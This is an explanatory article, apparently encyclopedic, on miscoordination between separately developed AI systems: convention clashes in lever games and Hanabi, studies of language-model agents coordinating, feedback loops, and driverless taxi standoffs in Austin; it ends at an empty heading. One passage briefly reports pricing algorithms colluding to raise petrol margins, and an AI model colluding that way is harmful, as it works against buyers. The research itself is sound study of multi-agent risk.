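# Miscoordination between independently developed AI systems as a safety risk

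## What miscoordination is and why separate development invites it

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same or nearly the same goal to act compatibly. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but if one who keeps left meets one who keeps right on a narrow road, they will collide, even though both are careful and want to get home. Each rule is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to act, which works only if the others follow it too.

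Human drivers learn local conventions from the law, lessons and the cars around them. Companies that build software for driving, trading or running equipment can each choose conventions alone, sometimes without noticing that there was a choice to make. The safety concern is that products that work well by themselves will fail when they interact on roads, in markets or on shared infrastructure. Most of the theory comes from research on learned agents, which are programs that improve by trial and error against a numerical reward, but many of the best-documented failures involve ordinary software that doesn't learn. A learned convention can be harder to fix than a rule a programmer can read and change, because it may exist only in the behaviour of a trained network.

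### Self-play and the ten levers

Developers often train or test a system with copies of itself, a method called *self-play*. It produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In those games one player's gain is the other's loss, and an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, so it does no harm that the program has only played itself.

Cooperative tasks offer no such guarantee. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe robots that must avoid each other by swerving left or right. Self-play settles on one side at random, so two robots from the same training run always pass safely, but two from separate runs crash half the time. Researchers call the pairing of separately developed systems *cross-play*. The robots lack *zero-shot coordination*, the ability to coordinate with an unfamiliar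 partner at the first meeting, without prior agreement on the task.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. If they pull the same one, they receive its reward, and otherwise nothing. The reward is 1 for nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The nine have no labels that both players can see, so the players have no shared way to single one out.

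Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine identical levers pay 1, and the odd one pays 0.9. A system trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy. Two such systems from separate training runs match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. If both players pull the odd lever, they get 0.9 every time. Choosing at random between the odd lever and the others doesn't improve on this. If both players pull the odd lever with probability *q* and spread the rest evenly over the other nine, their expected score is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9, which is largest at *q* = 1. The odd lever is therefore the right choice for separately trained systems, but self-play would not arrive at it because a system scores more with its copy on any of the other nine.

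Hu and colleagues propose a remedy, *other-play*, that changes the training objective. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected payoff when the two players follow strategies π¹ and π². Other-play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game's rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers and leaves the odd one in place. "Pull the third lever" now scores 1/9 on average, because the shuffled partner pulls the third lever one time in nine, while "Pull the odd lever" scores 0.9 under every shuffle.

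The odd lever is a good choice only if the designers have all adopted a method that leads to it. If everyone else has trained by self-play, nobody else pulls it, so a newcomer who does scores nothing, while a newcomer who picks among the other nine scores 0.11 on average. Treutlein and colleagues make the same comparison and find that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to choose at random among the nine.

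The lever game is a toy, so Hu and colleagues also tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and pass information through a limited supply of hints. The top score is 25. They trained twelve agents by one method, varying the network design and the random seed. Agents averaged 23.97 with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint as "play your second card".

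The size of that gap depends a good deal on the training recipe. When the researchers added a side task, predicting whether a card was playable, the cross-play score rose from 2.52, the lowest of the four recipes compared, to 17.65 with no other change. Combining the side task with other-play raised it to 22.07. However, all these agents came from one laboratory. Hu and colleagues used cross-play among them as a convenient proxy for play with agents from other recipes, reasoning that agents that fail with partners from their own recipe are unlikely to do better with partners from another. Other-play also helped in a small trial with people, where twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

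Other-play does not remove the need for agreement. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a game can have several strategies that score equally well under other-play but are incompatible with one another, so two developers who both use the method can still fail to coordinate. They proved that other-play is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues framed it if the players add a *tie-break rule*, a rule agreed beforehand for cases the situation itself does not settle, such as who yields on a road. But they pointed out that research on zero-shot coordination had set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaks. If two strangers each choose one of ten equivalent levers and get a reward of 1 only when they choose the same one, they get 0.1 on average. Communicating beforehand could raise that average, but greater intelligence on either side could not.

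### The safety argument as four premises

The worry about separately built AI systems applies to an industry only if four claims are all true there. Each claim can be true in one industry and false in another.

Many good joint strategies exist, and they are incompatible with one another. The lever game and Hanabi show this in small artificial settings whose designers removed every outside cue, but real situations have many cues. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would look for a friend they had lost in New York City. People can often answer, because some places stand out to anyone who knows the city. Systems that draw on the same human culture may find the same focal points. The direct test of whether they can coordinate is to pair two products that each succeed with their own copies.

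Developers mostly train and test their AI systems in isolation. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) state this without qualification in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Their generalisation dates from February 2025 and should be checked industry by industry, by asking whether a company ran its product against a competitor's current version before release. Isolation can arise without secrecy or carelessness. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) describe agents that different groups program at different times, before anyone knows they will need to work together. One of the agents may be an old system that no one can change any more.

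Hammond and colleagues note that miscoordination nearly disappears when agents want the same outcome and can communicate. One agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since the first has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. The risk remains when deployed systems meet with only a split second to act or no common channel, or when communication uses too many resources, arrives too late or would reveal private data. Agents must also interpret messages the same way. Two agents that exchange fluent English can still misunderstand each other if their developers connected the words to different tools and actions. The relevant facts are therefore how many seconds the agents have, whether both products support a common channel, and whether anyone has checked that a message triggers the same action on both sides.

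Finally, some of these meetings must be high-stakes for miscoordination to be more than a nuisance. Hammond and colleagues say that groups of AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to military commanders, and they expect energy management and transport to follow. For advanced agents, however, much of this was still a forecast. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the publication, acknowledged that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged. Ordinary automated software, by contrast, has run markets and networks for decades.

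The argument barely applies to two assistants arranging a meeting by e-mail, because they have minutes to sort out a misunderstanding and little to lose. It applies much more to two cars of different makes that reach a narrow gap at speed.

### Two routes to failure

Systems can fail together by two mechanisms that call for different repairs.

One kind of miscoordination is the clash of conventions described so far, in which each system follows a workable rule but the rules are incompatible. The result may be a collision or a *deadlock*, in which each party waits for another and none can proceed, as when two cars both give way. Agreeing on a common rule solves the problem, and often it hardly matters which one. For example, traffic works whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right.

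The other mechanism is instability. A controller, meaning any device or program that measures something and responds to it, can be steady by itself but become unsteady when its output feeds another controller whose output comes back. Engineers call this a *feedback loop*: each system's output becomes the other's input, so changes can grow. A made-up example shows how two trading programs can be unstable together even if each is stable when tested with a copy of itself. Program A watches only prices, and for each 1 per cent move in price it changes its trading volume by 2 per cent. Program B watches only volume, and for each 1 per cent change in volume it moves its price by 2 per cent. If A is tested with a copy of itself, a 1 per cent price shock causes a 2 per cent volume change, which the copy ignores, so the disturbance ends. Two copies of B are also stable. But when A is connected to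 B, a 1 per cent price shock returns as 4 per cent, then 16, then 64.

Both programs pass a self-play test here, as the Hanabi agents did, but this failure does not involve a convention. A and B could use the same message format, understand each other perfectly and still enter a runaway feedback loop. The fix is to limit how strongly each program responds, or to test the connected system before anyone relies on it. Hammond and colleagues observe that competition pushes firms towards trading programs that act much faster than the people who supervise them, so a loop can do its damage before anyone intervenes. They classify feedback loops under "destabilising dynamics", one of seven risk factors that can lead to several kinds of failure, and not as a form of miscoordination. A runaway loop still fits the definition given at the start when everyone in it would prefer it to be stable.

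### From emergent misbehaviour to cooperative AI

Computer scientists described the instability problem before they worried about learned agents. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul wrote about systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from the behaviour of their components, and called for research into how to anticipate, diagnose and reduce the unwanted cases. His examples came from ordinary engineering and included an Internet router feature that suppresses unstable routes, computers on a shared Ethernet cable that crowd one another out, and London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed when the first pedestrians crossed it.

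In *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student reviews from a course at Brown University, Gomez (2009) could not see how emergent misbehaviour differed from a plain bug, since whoever writes the software generally has a view of the whole system. Another student, reading the examples, kept thinking that someone should just fix the design. This objection is strong when one organisation owns all the parts, but weaker when five companies own one part each, because then nobody has a view of the whole and it is unclear who should fix the design. Rushby cautions in *Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI, that most of Mogul's cases concern lost performance and unfairness in operating systems and networks, not outright failure.

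Stone and colleagues, approaching the problem from robotics, asked readers to imagine a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. The bystanders all want to help, but they do not know one another, do not all speak the same language and have to divide up the work quickly. Stone and colleagues challenged the field to build a machine that could join such a team, and they proposed a test. The evaluator draws a task and a team that can do it, replaces a randomly chosen member with the candidate and records the score, then does the same with a rival candidate. After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total is the better team player. The result depends on the pool of teammates, which the evaluator has to choose.

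Stone and colleagues tried to make one agent flexible enough to work with whatever partners it meets. Researchers studying zero-shot coordination look for a method that all developers could use so that their agents can coordinate. By 2020 both problems belonged to a wider subfield, cooperative AI, which studies how to build AI systems that help people and machines solve cooperation problems. Allan Dafoe and co-authors helped to set out the subfield that year.

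### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation is desirable. In a talk also called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond (2023) asked first whether cooperation is desirable and then, if it is, what sort of game the agents are playing. When cooperation is desirable, failure to cooperate is *miscoordination* if the agents have the same objective and *conflict* if their objectives differ. The report uses "conflict" broadly, for any outcome that could be improved for some party without making the others worse off. *Collusion* is undesirable cooperation, such as sellers keeping prices high at the expense of buyers.

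The strict definition of miscoordination requires that the agents share an objective, meaning that they win or lose as a team. Two agents that want the same prize do not meet this standard if only one of them can win it. People seldom meet it either. The report gives the example of teammates who want to win the match but also each want to be the one who scores.

Road users have nearly, but not entirely, the same goal. Suppose that at a narrow gap, going first is worth 1 to each car, going second is worth 0.9 and a crash is worth −1,000. Avoiding the crash matters far more than going first, so Hammond and colleagues count such cases as near enough to a shared goal. But a manufacturer still gains slightly by programming its cars to insist on going first, provided that other makes give way, and if two manufacturers both do this, their cars crash. An agreed rule for the gap therefore has to be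 one that the firms have reason to keep, a stronger requirement than the choice of which side to drive on involves.

Traders in a market have even more mixed interests, because they compete with one another but nearly all of them lose if trading breaks down. Cooperation in a market can also be harmful. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent in local markets with two sellers. Pricing programs can therefore fail by reacting wildly to one another or by settling on high prices together, and fixing the first problem could cause the second.

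Hammond and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will tend to recede as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though they allow for risks in the near term. In a footnote they contrast this with conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse because the agents' own objectives conflict with the result people want. Their expectation about miscoordination deserves weight because their report argues that multi-agent risks get too little attention. It is still a judgement about a trend, however, and others who expect the problem to fade rely more on markets and liability than on capability.

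How far this expectation holds depends on what blocks coordination. A capable agent can spot the lever that differs from the rest, ask a question when there is time, or infer a partner's habits from a few moves. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents built on the same underlying model may also find it easier to reason about one another. But none of this helps agents that must pick the same one of ten identical levers without communicating, and better reasoning will not by itself slow down a loop that runs faster than anyone can reason about it.

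## Clashing conventions among language-model agents from different developers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, offer the most hope for coordination between separately built systems. Rival developers train them on largely the same material, an enormous sample of human writing, before adjusting them in different ways. They therefore share far more than the Hanabi agents that did so badly with unfamiliar partners, which had learned from scratch and had little in common but the rules of the game. Language models can name the landmarks of New York, explain who gives way at a junction and describe the customs of experienced Hanabi players.

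If this common background makes the models favour the same focal points, two of them might coordinate the first time they interact, without any agreement between their developers. It might also make them reason alike, so each could predict its partner by working out what it would do in the same position. Developers now connect language models to tools and let them act over many steps as *agents*. Some products already combine agents powered by different companies' models, such as the programming tool Cursor, where they work together on the same code.

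### Nine small games

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether two kinds of language-model agent coordinate with unfamiliar partners in nine small cooperative games. A text agent reads a description of the game and chooses each move during play. A code agent reads the description once and writes a short program, with a part for each player, which then plays without further input from the model. The prompts explained that scores would depend on play with independently developed partners, which might not share the models' habits.

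Five models each wrote six programs per game: GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Gemini 3 Pro (Google), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) and DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek). Each pairing played 100 rounds. In the table, self-play joins the two halves of one program, and cross-play joins halves written by different models. The third column gives the score a pair can secure without relying on any convention, where such a score exists.

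| Game | Task | Score without a convention | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal a hidden animal with a lamp, or pay to reveal it | 5 | 9.8 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | The same over ten rounds, with levers in place of animals | 50 | 96.3 | 25.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | The same, but neither player knows which button produces which signal | 50 | 73.4 | 51.2 |
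| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a hidden card through a choice of action; one code is best | 8 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, but two codes are equally good | 8 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Matrix Game | Meet on a rewarded cell of a grid | – | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel whose middle fits only one player | – | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both players stay on it for more than one turn | – | −184.6 | −146.9 |
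| Permuted Levers | Pick the same one of five levers over ten rounds, each player seeing a different numbering | – | 4.6 | 5.5 |

In Cat and Dog, Ad-Hoc Conventions and Tiny Hanabi, programs written by different models scored less together than they could have secured by sending no signals. In Permuted Levers, however, programs by different models did slightly better together than the two halves of a single program. In Brittle Bridge, several programs by Claude and DeepSeek brought the bridge down even when paired with their own other half, which was a failure of planning rather than a clash of conventions.

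The evidence on text agents is thinner, because prompting a model for every move costs more. Hayler and colleagues ran the nine games with only two text agents, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and paired each with another instance of itself. They mixed different models only in Cat and Dog, a guessing game and a reduced form of Hanabi. Even when paired with copies of themselves, the two models failed in seven of the nine games by the researchers' standard, which requires close to zero failures. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, about one game in five ended with no points.

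### Cat and Dog, worked through

In a cooperative game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, tries to name it. Alice can switch on a lamp on Bob's side or leave it off, with no penalty for either. She can also remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Unless she ends the game, Bob can then guess, which gives the pair a reward of 10 if he is right and a penalty of 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

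If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and the pair is certain to score 10 − 5 = 5. If she uses the lamp, the score depends on whether Bob interprets the signal as she intended. If he does so with probability *p*, the expected score is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10, which exceeds 5 only when *p* is above 0.75. Two strangers who each pick a code at random match half the time, so their average score is 0.

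A shared culture could solve the problem without making everyone agree. Alice should signal if more than three quarters of her possible partners use her code. A whole population needs more agreement than that, because either member of a pair can deviate. If a majority share *s* of models reads "on" as "cat" and the rest read it as "dog", two models drawn at random match with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)², which exceeds 0.75 only when *s* is above about 0.85.

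The models did not get near that level. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose opposite conventions, each for a reason that seems plausible on its own. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, had to report a cat or a dog. It wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and considered the guaranteed 5. It then decided that "on" should mean "cat", because switching on a lamp is an action and an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described "on = dog" as the natural convention because a lit lamp is an active warning, and it did not consider declining to guess.

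Gemini 3 Pro kept to its code consistently, so it coordinated well with itself. A developer who tested it only in self-play would have seen no problem. The programs showed the same pattern. Those written by GPT-5.2 averaged 9.54 with each other and −3.03 with programs by other models. Programs written in separate runs of the same model do not always coordinate well either. Those by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.50 with each other, though this figure comes from only three pairings.

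Several models had no code. When Hayler and colleagues put the same position to each model 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the lamp on whichever animal they saw, so the lamp carried no information. The researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical instance of the same model, which a model with a stable idea of the natural code could have used to score 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 per cent of trials, down from about 75 per cent, and switched the lamp on for both animals. This counts against the hope that a model can predict its partner by consulting its own inclinations, which works only if those inclinations are stable.

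### When words help and when they mislead

Language models can use labels to coordinate, which ordinary learned agents cannot easily do. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees that choice before replying. Playing B guarantees 8 points. Using A and C as a code for the two cards earns 10 if both players use the same code, but there are two possible codes, as in Cat and Dog. An algorithm that ignores labels has no basis for choosing between them, so it plays B and scores 8. The language models' programs converged on A for 1 and C for 2, because this follows alphabetical order, and averaged 9.5 points with programs by other models.

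The same habit of following alphabetical order was harmful in the original Tiny Hanabi, where the payoffs favour A for card 2 and C for card 1. GPT-5.2 worked this out. Claude Opus 4.5 chose A for card 1 and B for card 2, described this as natural, and accepted a lower expected score. Because some programs followed the payoffs and others followed alphabetical order, the cross-play score fell to 6.5, below the safe score of 8.

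Models that pair items by their order can still clash if they order them differently. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast paired signals with levers in the order the prompt listed them, so "square" meant "blue". Gemini 3 Pro sorted both lists alphabetically, so "circle" meant "blue", and argued that both sides would find this salient. In Cat and Dog, some programs put "on" first and matched it with "cat", while others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". Translation can also reverse alphabetical order, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Two agents that visit the same website in different languages could therefore both sort correctly and still clash.

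Hayler and colleagues also tested a game in which a pair could coordinate on either the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or a lever marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro always chose the highest reward, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. Schelling's focal points help players coordinate when one option stands out, but here two options stood out for different reasons.

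The strongest support for shared human reasoning comes from a guessing game called Hint–Guess. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and must point to it by showing a card from their own hand. Sometimes the best hint shares no feature with the target, and the partner has to find the answer by elimination. Text agents built on models from four developers paired well, matched the scores of human players and chose the hint a person would choose in nearly every trial. The code agents did badly because they fell back on sorting and position. In Hint–Guess, both players can work out the link between a hint and its target from the meaning of the cards, whereas nothing in Cat and Dog connects a lamp to a cat. Shared training seems to help in games like Hint–Guess and to give false confidence in games like Cat and Dog.

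### Whether more capable models coordinate better

The Cat and Dog results are mixed evidence for the expectation, noted in Section 1, that miscoordination will recede as AI systems improve. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy, which is to remove the wall when playing Alice and decline to interpret the lamp when playing Bob, but much larger models did not. More reasoning made some models worse. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to believe that a shared code existed.

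Hayler and colleagues later tested newer models as Alice. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in none of 100 trials at low effort, 13 per cent at medium and 74 per cent at high. Grok 4.5 went from 26 to 49 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11 per cent at high effort, far below the older GPT-5.2. These trials measured how often Alice took the safe option, but not how her signals worked with real partners, so a low rate is a warning sign and not a measured loss. A small rerun did pair recent models. The twelve pairings of different models among Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 averaged about 2.9, with only five games per pairing. That is below the 5 that Alice would score by always removing the wall. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 as Alice with every partner, so it had apparently dropped its predecessor's habit of signalling.

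More capable models are therefore not reliably better at coordinating, but some improve when they reason for longer. Nobody trained these models for this task, and the cautious strategy is easy to describe, so the pattern may well change again with the next versions.

### Mixed teams in longer games

A Hanabi study provides evidence against clashing conventions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play the full game in teams of two to five. In their cross-play test, each player kept its own notes from turn to turn. Teams made up entirely of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 out of 25, and teams of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored between those two averages. In five-player teams, where Grok 3 Mini played only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

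If the two models had used incompatible conventions, the mixed teams should have scored below the single-model teams of both, as the mismatched agents did in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi test. But Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models and call the evidence preliminary. They also scored more leniently than Hayler and colleagues, letting a team that ran out of lives keep its points instead of giving it zero.

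A misread hint can end a game of Hanabi. Hayler and colleagues used a reduced version with three colours, three ranks and one life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to get GPT-5.2 to play a red 1 that GPT-5.2 had just drawn. The hint also touched an older yellow 1, a duplicate of a card already on the table. GPT-5.2, unlike Gemini 3 Pro, was following the Good Touch Principle, a convention among human players of hinting only at cards that will be played. It played the older card first and lost the team's only life, and the team scored 0.

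Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested teams of three agents in a survival game where they could gather materials, build, fight and message one another. Some tasks required several agents to act in the same step, or one agent to quickly finish what another had started. The researchers formed six mixed teams and compared each team's results with the average of its three models' results when each model played in a team of its own copies. All six mixed teams earned a smaller share of the reward for coordinated tasks, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while five earned more on ordinary tasks.

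Mixing developers probably did not cause that loss. Only three of the six teams mixed developers, and they lost between 2.2 and 3.0 points. The other three used only Google models, and one of them, which combined a strong Gemini model with two smaller Gemma models, lost 6.9 points. When a task requires all the agents to be in the same place at the same time, the weakest can hold back the whole team, so differences in ability could produce much of the loss without any clash of conventions.

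### Agents that can talk

In most of these games the players could not speak freely. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) let two agents talk in any format for up to 50 turns to solve a 6 × 6 maze together. Both agents had the same maze, but a different half of the squares was hidden from each, and they had to agree on every move. A third model extracted the route from the conversation and checked it under many possible coordinate systems, so that the agents did not lose points for unusual notation.

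The researchers tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves. Most could solve the maze alone, even when they received the two half-maps separately and had to combine them. Almost all did worse when working with a copy. This comparison isolates the effect of having to reach a common understanding, because ability and developer stay the same.

In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave maze squares as (row, column) without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row). The error was not apparent at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. Agents can also differ on whether to count from the top or the bottom of the maze, whether to start at zero or one, and whether to describe directions instead of squares.

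Being able to talk is not enough for agents to coordinate, but a careful opening message can remove most of the difficulty if there is time for one. OpenAI's o3 began by setting out a full notation, fixing the starting square and asking for the missing information. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which could also solve the maze alone, explained only what the symbols meant, and its results with a copy of itself were drastically worse. Across a large sample of conversations, Davidson and colleagues found that pairs that established common ground got better results. In mixed pairs, the agent that spoke first strongly influenced the outcome, and letting a stronger model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap.

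### Opposite rules added after the shared training

Developers also *fine-tune* their models, which means they train them further on a narrower set of examples. Hammond and colleagues used fine-tuning in a small driving experiment. Pairs of base models, which had no special driving rules, failed to coordinate in 2 of 40 trials. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on opposite rules for yielding, pairs failed in 31 of 40.

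The researchers created that clash deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often rival companies will create one by accident. The 2 in 40 figure suggests that general training already gives models a compatible idea of how to yield in ordinary situations. The experiment does show that later training can override that common background. A company that fine-tunes on its own records from one country, or on its own fleet's habits, could teach its model a rule that conflicts with another company's without noticing.

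### When models are too alike

Agents sometimes need to behave differently from each other to be compatible. For example, two models that reason identically may both wait at a narrow gap in the road. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in one-shot games without communication, telling each that its partner was running the same model. They scaled the results so that 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst and 0 is a standard game-theoretic benchmark for players who choose independently.

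In one study, copies of the same model often coordinated well when the game rewarded matching choices. When the two players had to choose different actions, three of Google's small open models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome, because both copies chose the same action for the same reasons. Two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored clearly above zero, so pairing a model with itself does not always cause this problem. The study did not pair models from different developers, and its findings apply to such pairs only to the extent that the models reason alike.

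But the hope for automatic compatibility rests on the same assumption. If common training text makes rival products choose the same meeting place, it may also make them both give way, go for the same resource, or share a mistaken belief about a situation. Greater similarity therefore helps when agents need to make the same choice, but it can hurt when they need to act differently or catch each other's errors.

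### A shared definition of coordination

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents a common text, called a *coordination-friendly definition*. It contains general advice for situations in which no convention exists, rather than a specific convention such as "on means cat". Their handwritten version tells a model to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and offers two checks: whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the one in use, and whether two interchangeable players could swap roles. The researchers added this text to the prompt.

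In Cat and Dog it worked almost completely. Every pairing of recent text agents scored exactly 5, and the cross-play score between code agents rose from −0.5 to 4.5. Giving the models worked examples of good coordination from other games, without stating the principle, helped much less. Code agents gained little in other games. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, their cross-play score rose from 25.5 to 36.2, still below the 50 a pair can guarantee by revealing the answer every time.

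The definition also made agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, a pair can agree on a code in the first rounds and benefit from it in later ones. Without the definition, text agents did this well when paired with copies of themselves, with Grok 4.1 Fast averaging 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaging 82.7. With it, both scored 50, because they paid to reveal the answer in every round and never built a code. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the definition discouraged the alphabetical code that had worked, and the cross-play score between code agents fell from 9.5 to 7.1. In Brittle Bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast stopped breaking the bridge, which greatly improved its average score, but its failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent because the two agents deadlocked at the edge of the bridge.

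The researchers then automated the search for a better definition. A language model repeatedly rewrote it, and programs revised to follow each version played against one another in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The researchers kept the best versions. The resulting definition is about a third as long as the handwritten one. Under it, an agent should prefer actions that make sense under several readings a partner might have, and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten definition did and brought modest gains when different models played together. Neither definition improved the text agents' scores in the reduced Hanabi.

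Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution a better failure than misplaced confidence. That is reasonable when an agent has a safe option, as Alice does when she can pay to remove the wall. Brittle Bridge has no safe option because somebody has to go first, and a rule against arbitrary roles takes away the only way to decide who. The proposal also depends on competing developers adopting the same text, but the definition gives them no reason to.

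## Standoffs and stop-and-go waves among automated vehicles of different makes

When two cars meet on a street too narrow for both, one has to go first, as one of the players does in Brittle Bridge. Human drivers settle this with a wave of the hand or by reversing a few yards, but driverless taxis have no driver to wave. In Austin, Texas, Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet), Amazon's Zoox and Tesla all run driverless taxis, each with its own driving software, so taxis from rival companies now meet on the road.

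Automated cars can also be unstable as a group, when each car overreacts slightly to the one ahead and a small slowdown grows into a jam. The evidence comes from *adaptive cruise control*, which keeps a chosen distance from the car in front. This software runs in cars that people drive themselves and is far simpler than the software in a driverless taxi.

### A loop of waiting cars

A *wait-for graph* shows whether a group of cars is in deadlock. Each car is a dot, and an arrow points from each waiting car to the car it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, no car in the loop can move until one of them changes its plan.

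Suppose a northbound and a southbound car meet between two rows of parked cars, with room for only one to pass. The northbound car stops to let the other through. If the southbound car keeps going, the street clears in a few seconds. If it also stops, each car waits for the other and neither moves.

Waiting loops can involve more cars. At a crossroads where everyone must give way to traffic from the right, four cars that arrive together from different directions each wait for the car on their right. None can go, even though all four follow the same rule, so a shared rule prevents deadlock only if it also covers cases like this.

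A queue differs from a standoff because the vehicle at the front is not waiting for any of the others. The blog post *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in the lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from overtaking. Agreeing on who gives way would not have helped, because the cars needed a way to decide when to cross the double line.

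### Three taxis in Austin

People in Austin filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab stuck together on a busy street in October 2026. *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs "Fight" for Position on Busy Street*, from the US radio station 610 KONA, dates the meeting to 25 October, during the city's Formula 1 weekend. The fullest description is in *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?"), from World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. Parked cars lined both sides of the street. The Waymo and the Cybercab were heading the same way, but a parked car blocked the Cybercab, and the Waymo took the middle of the road. The Zoox then came from the opposite direction and backed up gradually until a parked car behind it left no more room. The Waymo kept closing in, although there seemed to be space to pass beside the Zoox.

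The Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) that the Cybercab reversed to make way and the Waymo inched forward. 610 KONA says the Waymo steered around a stopped Cybercab before it met the Zoox, which fits the newspaper's version better, but the station's page mistakenly calls all three cars Cybercabs. According to World Journal, the video ends before the cars get free, so it does not show whether they resolved the standoff themselves or someone had to move them. None of these reports quotes the companies or the city.

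One explanation from online commenters was that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and treated it as a car it was following. 凤凰网 blamed the lack of any way for rival systems to negotiate. Both are guesses, and the second fits the described movements poorly. In either version of events, one car was giving way and the other was going forward, so their choices were compatible. If the newspaper's version is right, the Zoox ran out of road and the Waymo did not use the gap beside it, which could happen even if both cars had identical rules about yielding.

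The city could not have set its own rule for such streets because Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017. KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) explained the ban after an earlier incident.

About a week later, a passenger in a Cybercab photographed another encounter in Austin. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports, based on the passenger's posts, that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab. Another Waymo then pulled up behind, so the Cybercab could not move forward or back. If the passenger was right, the cause was the first Waymo's driving error, since both companies presumably program their cars to keep to the correct side.

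### Standoffs within one fleet

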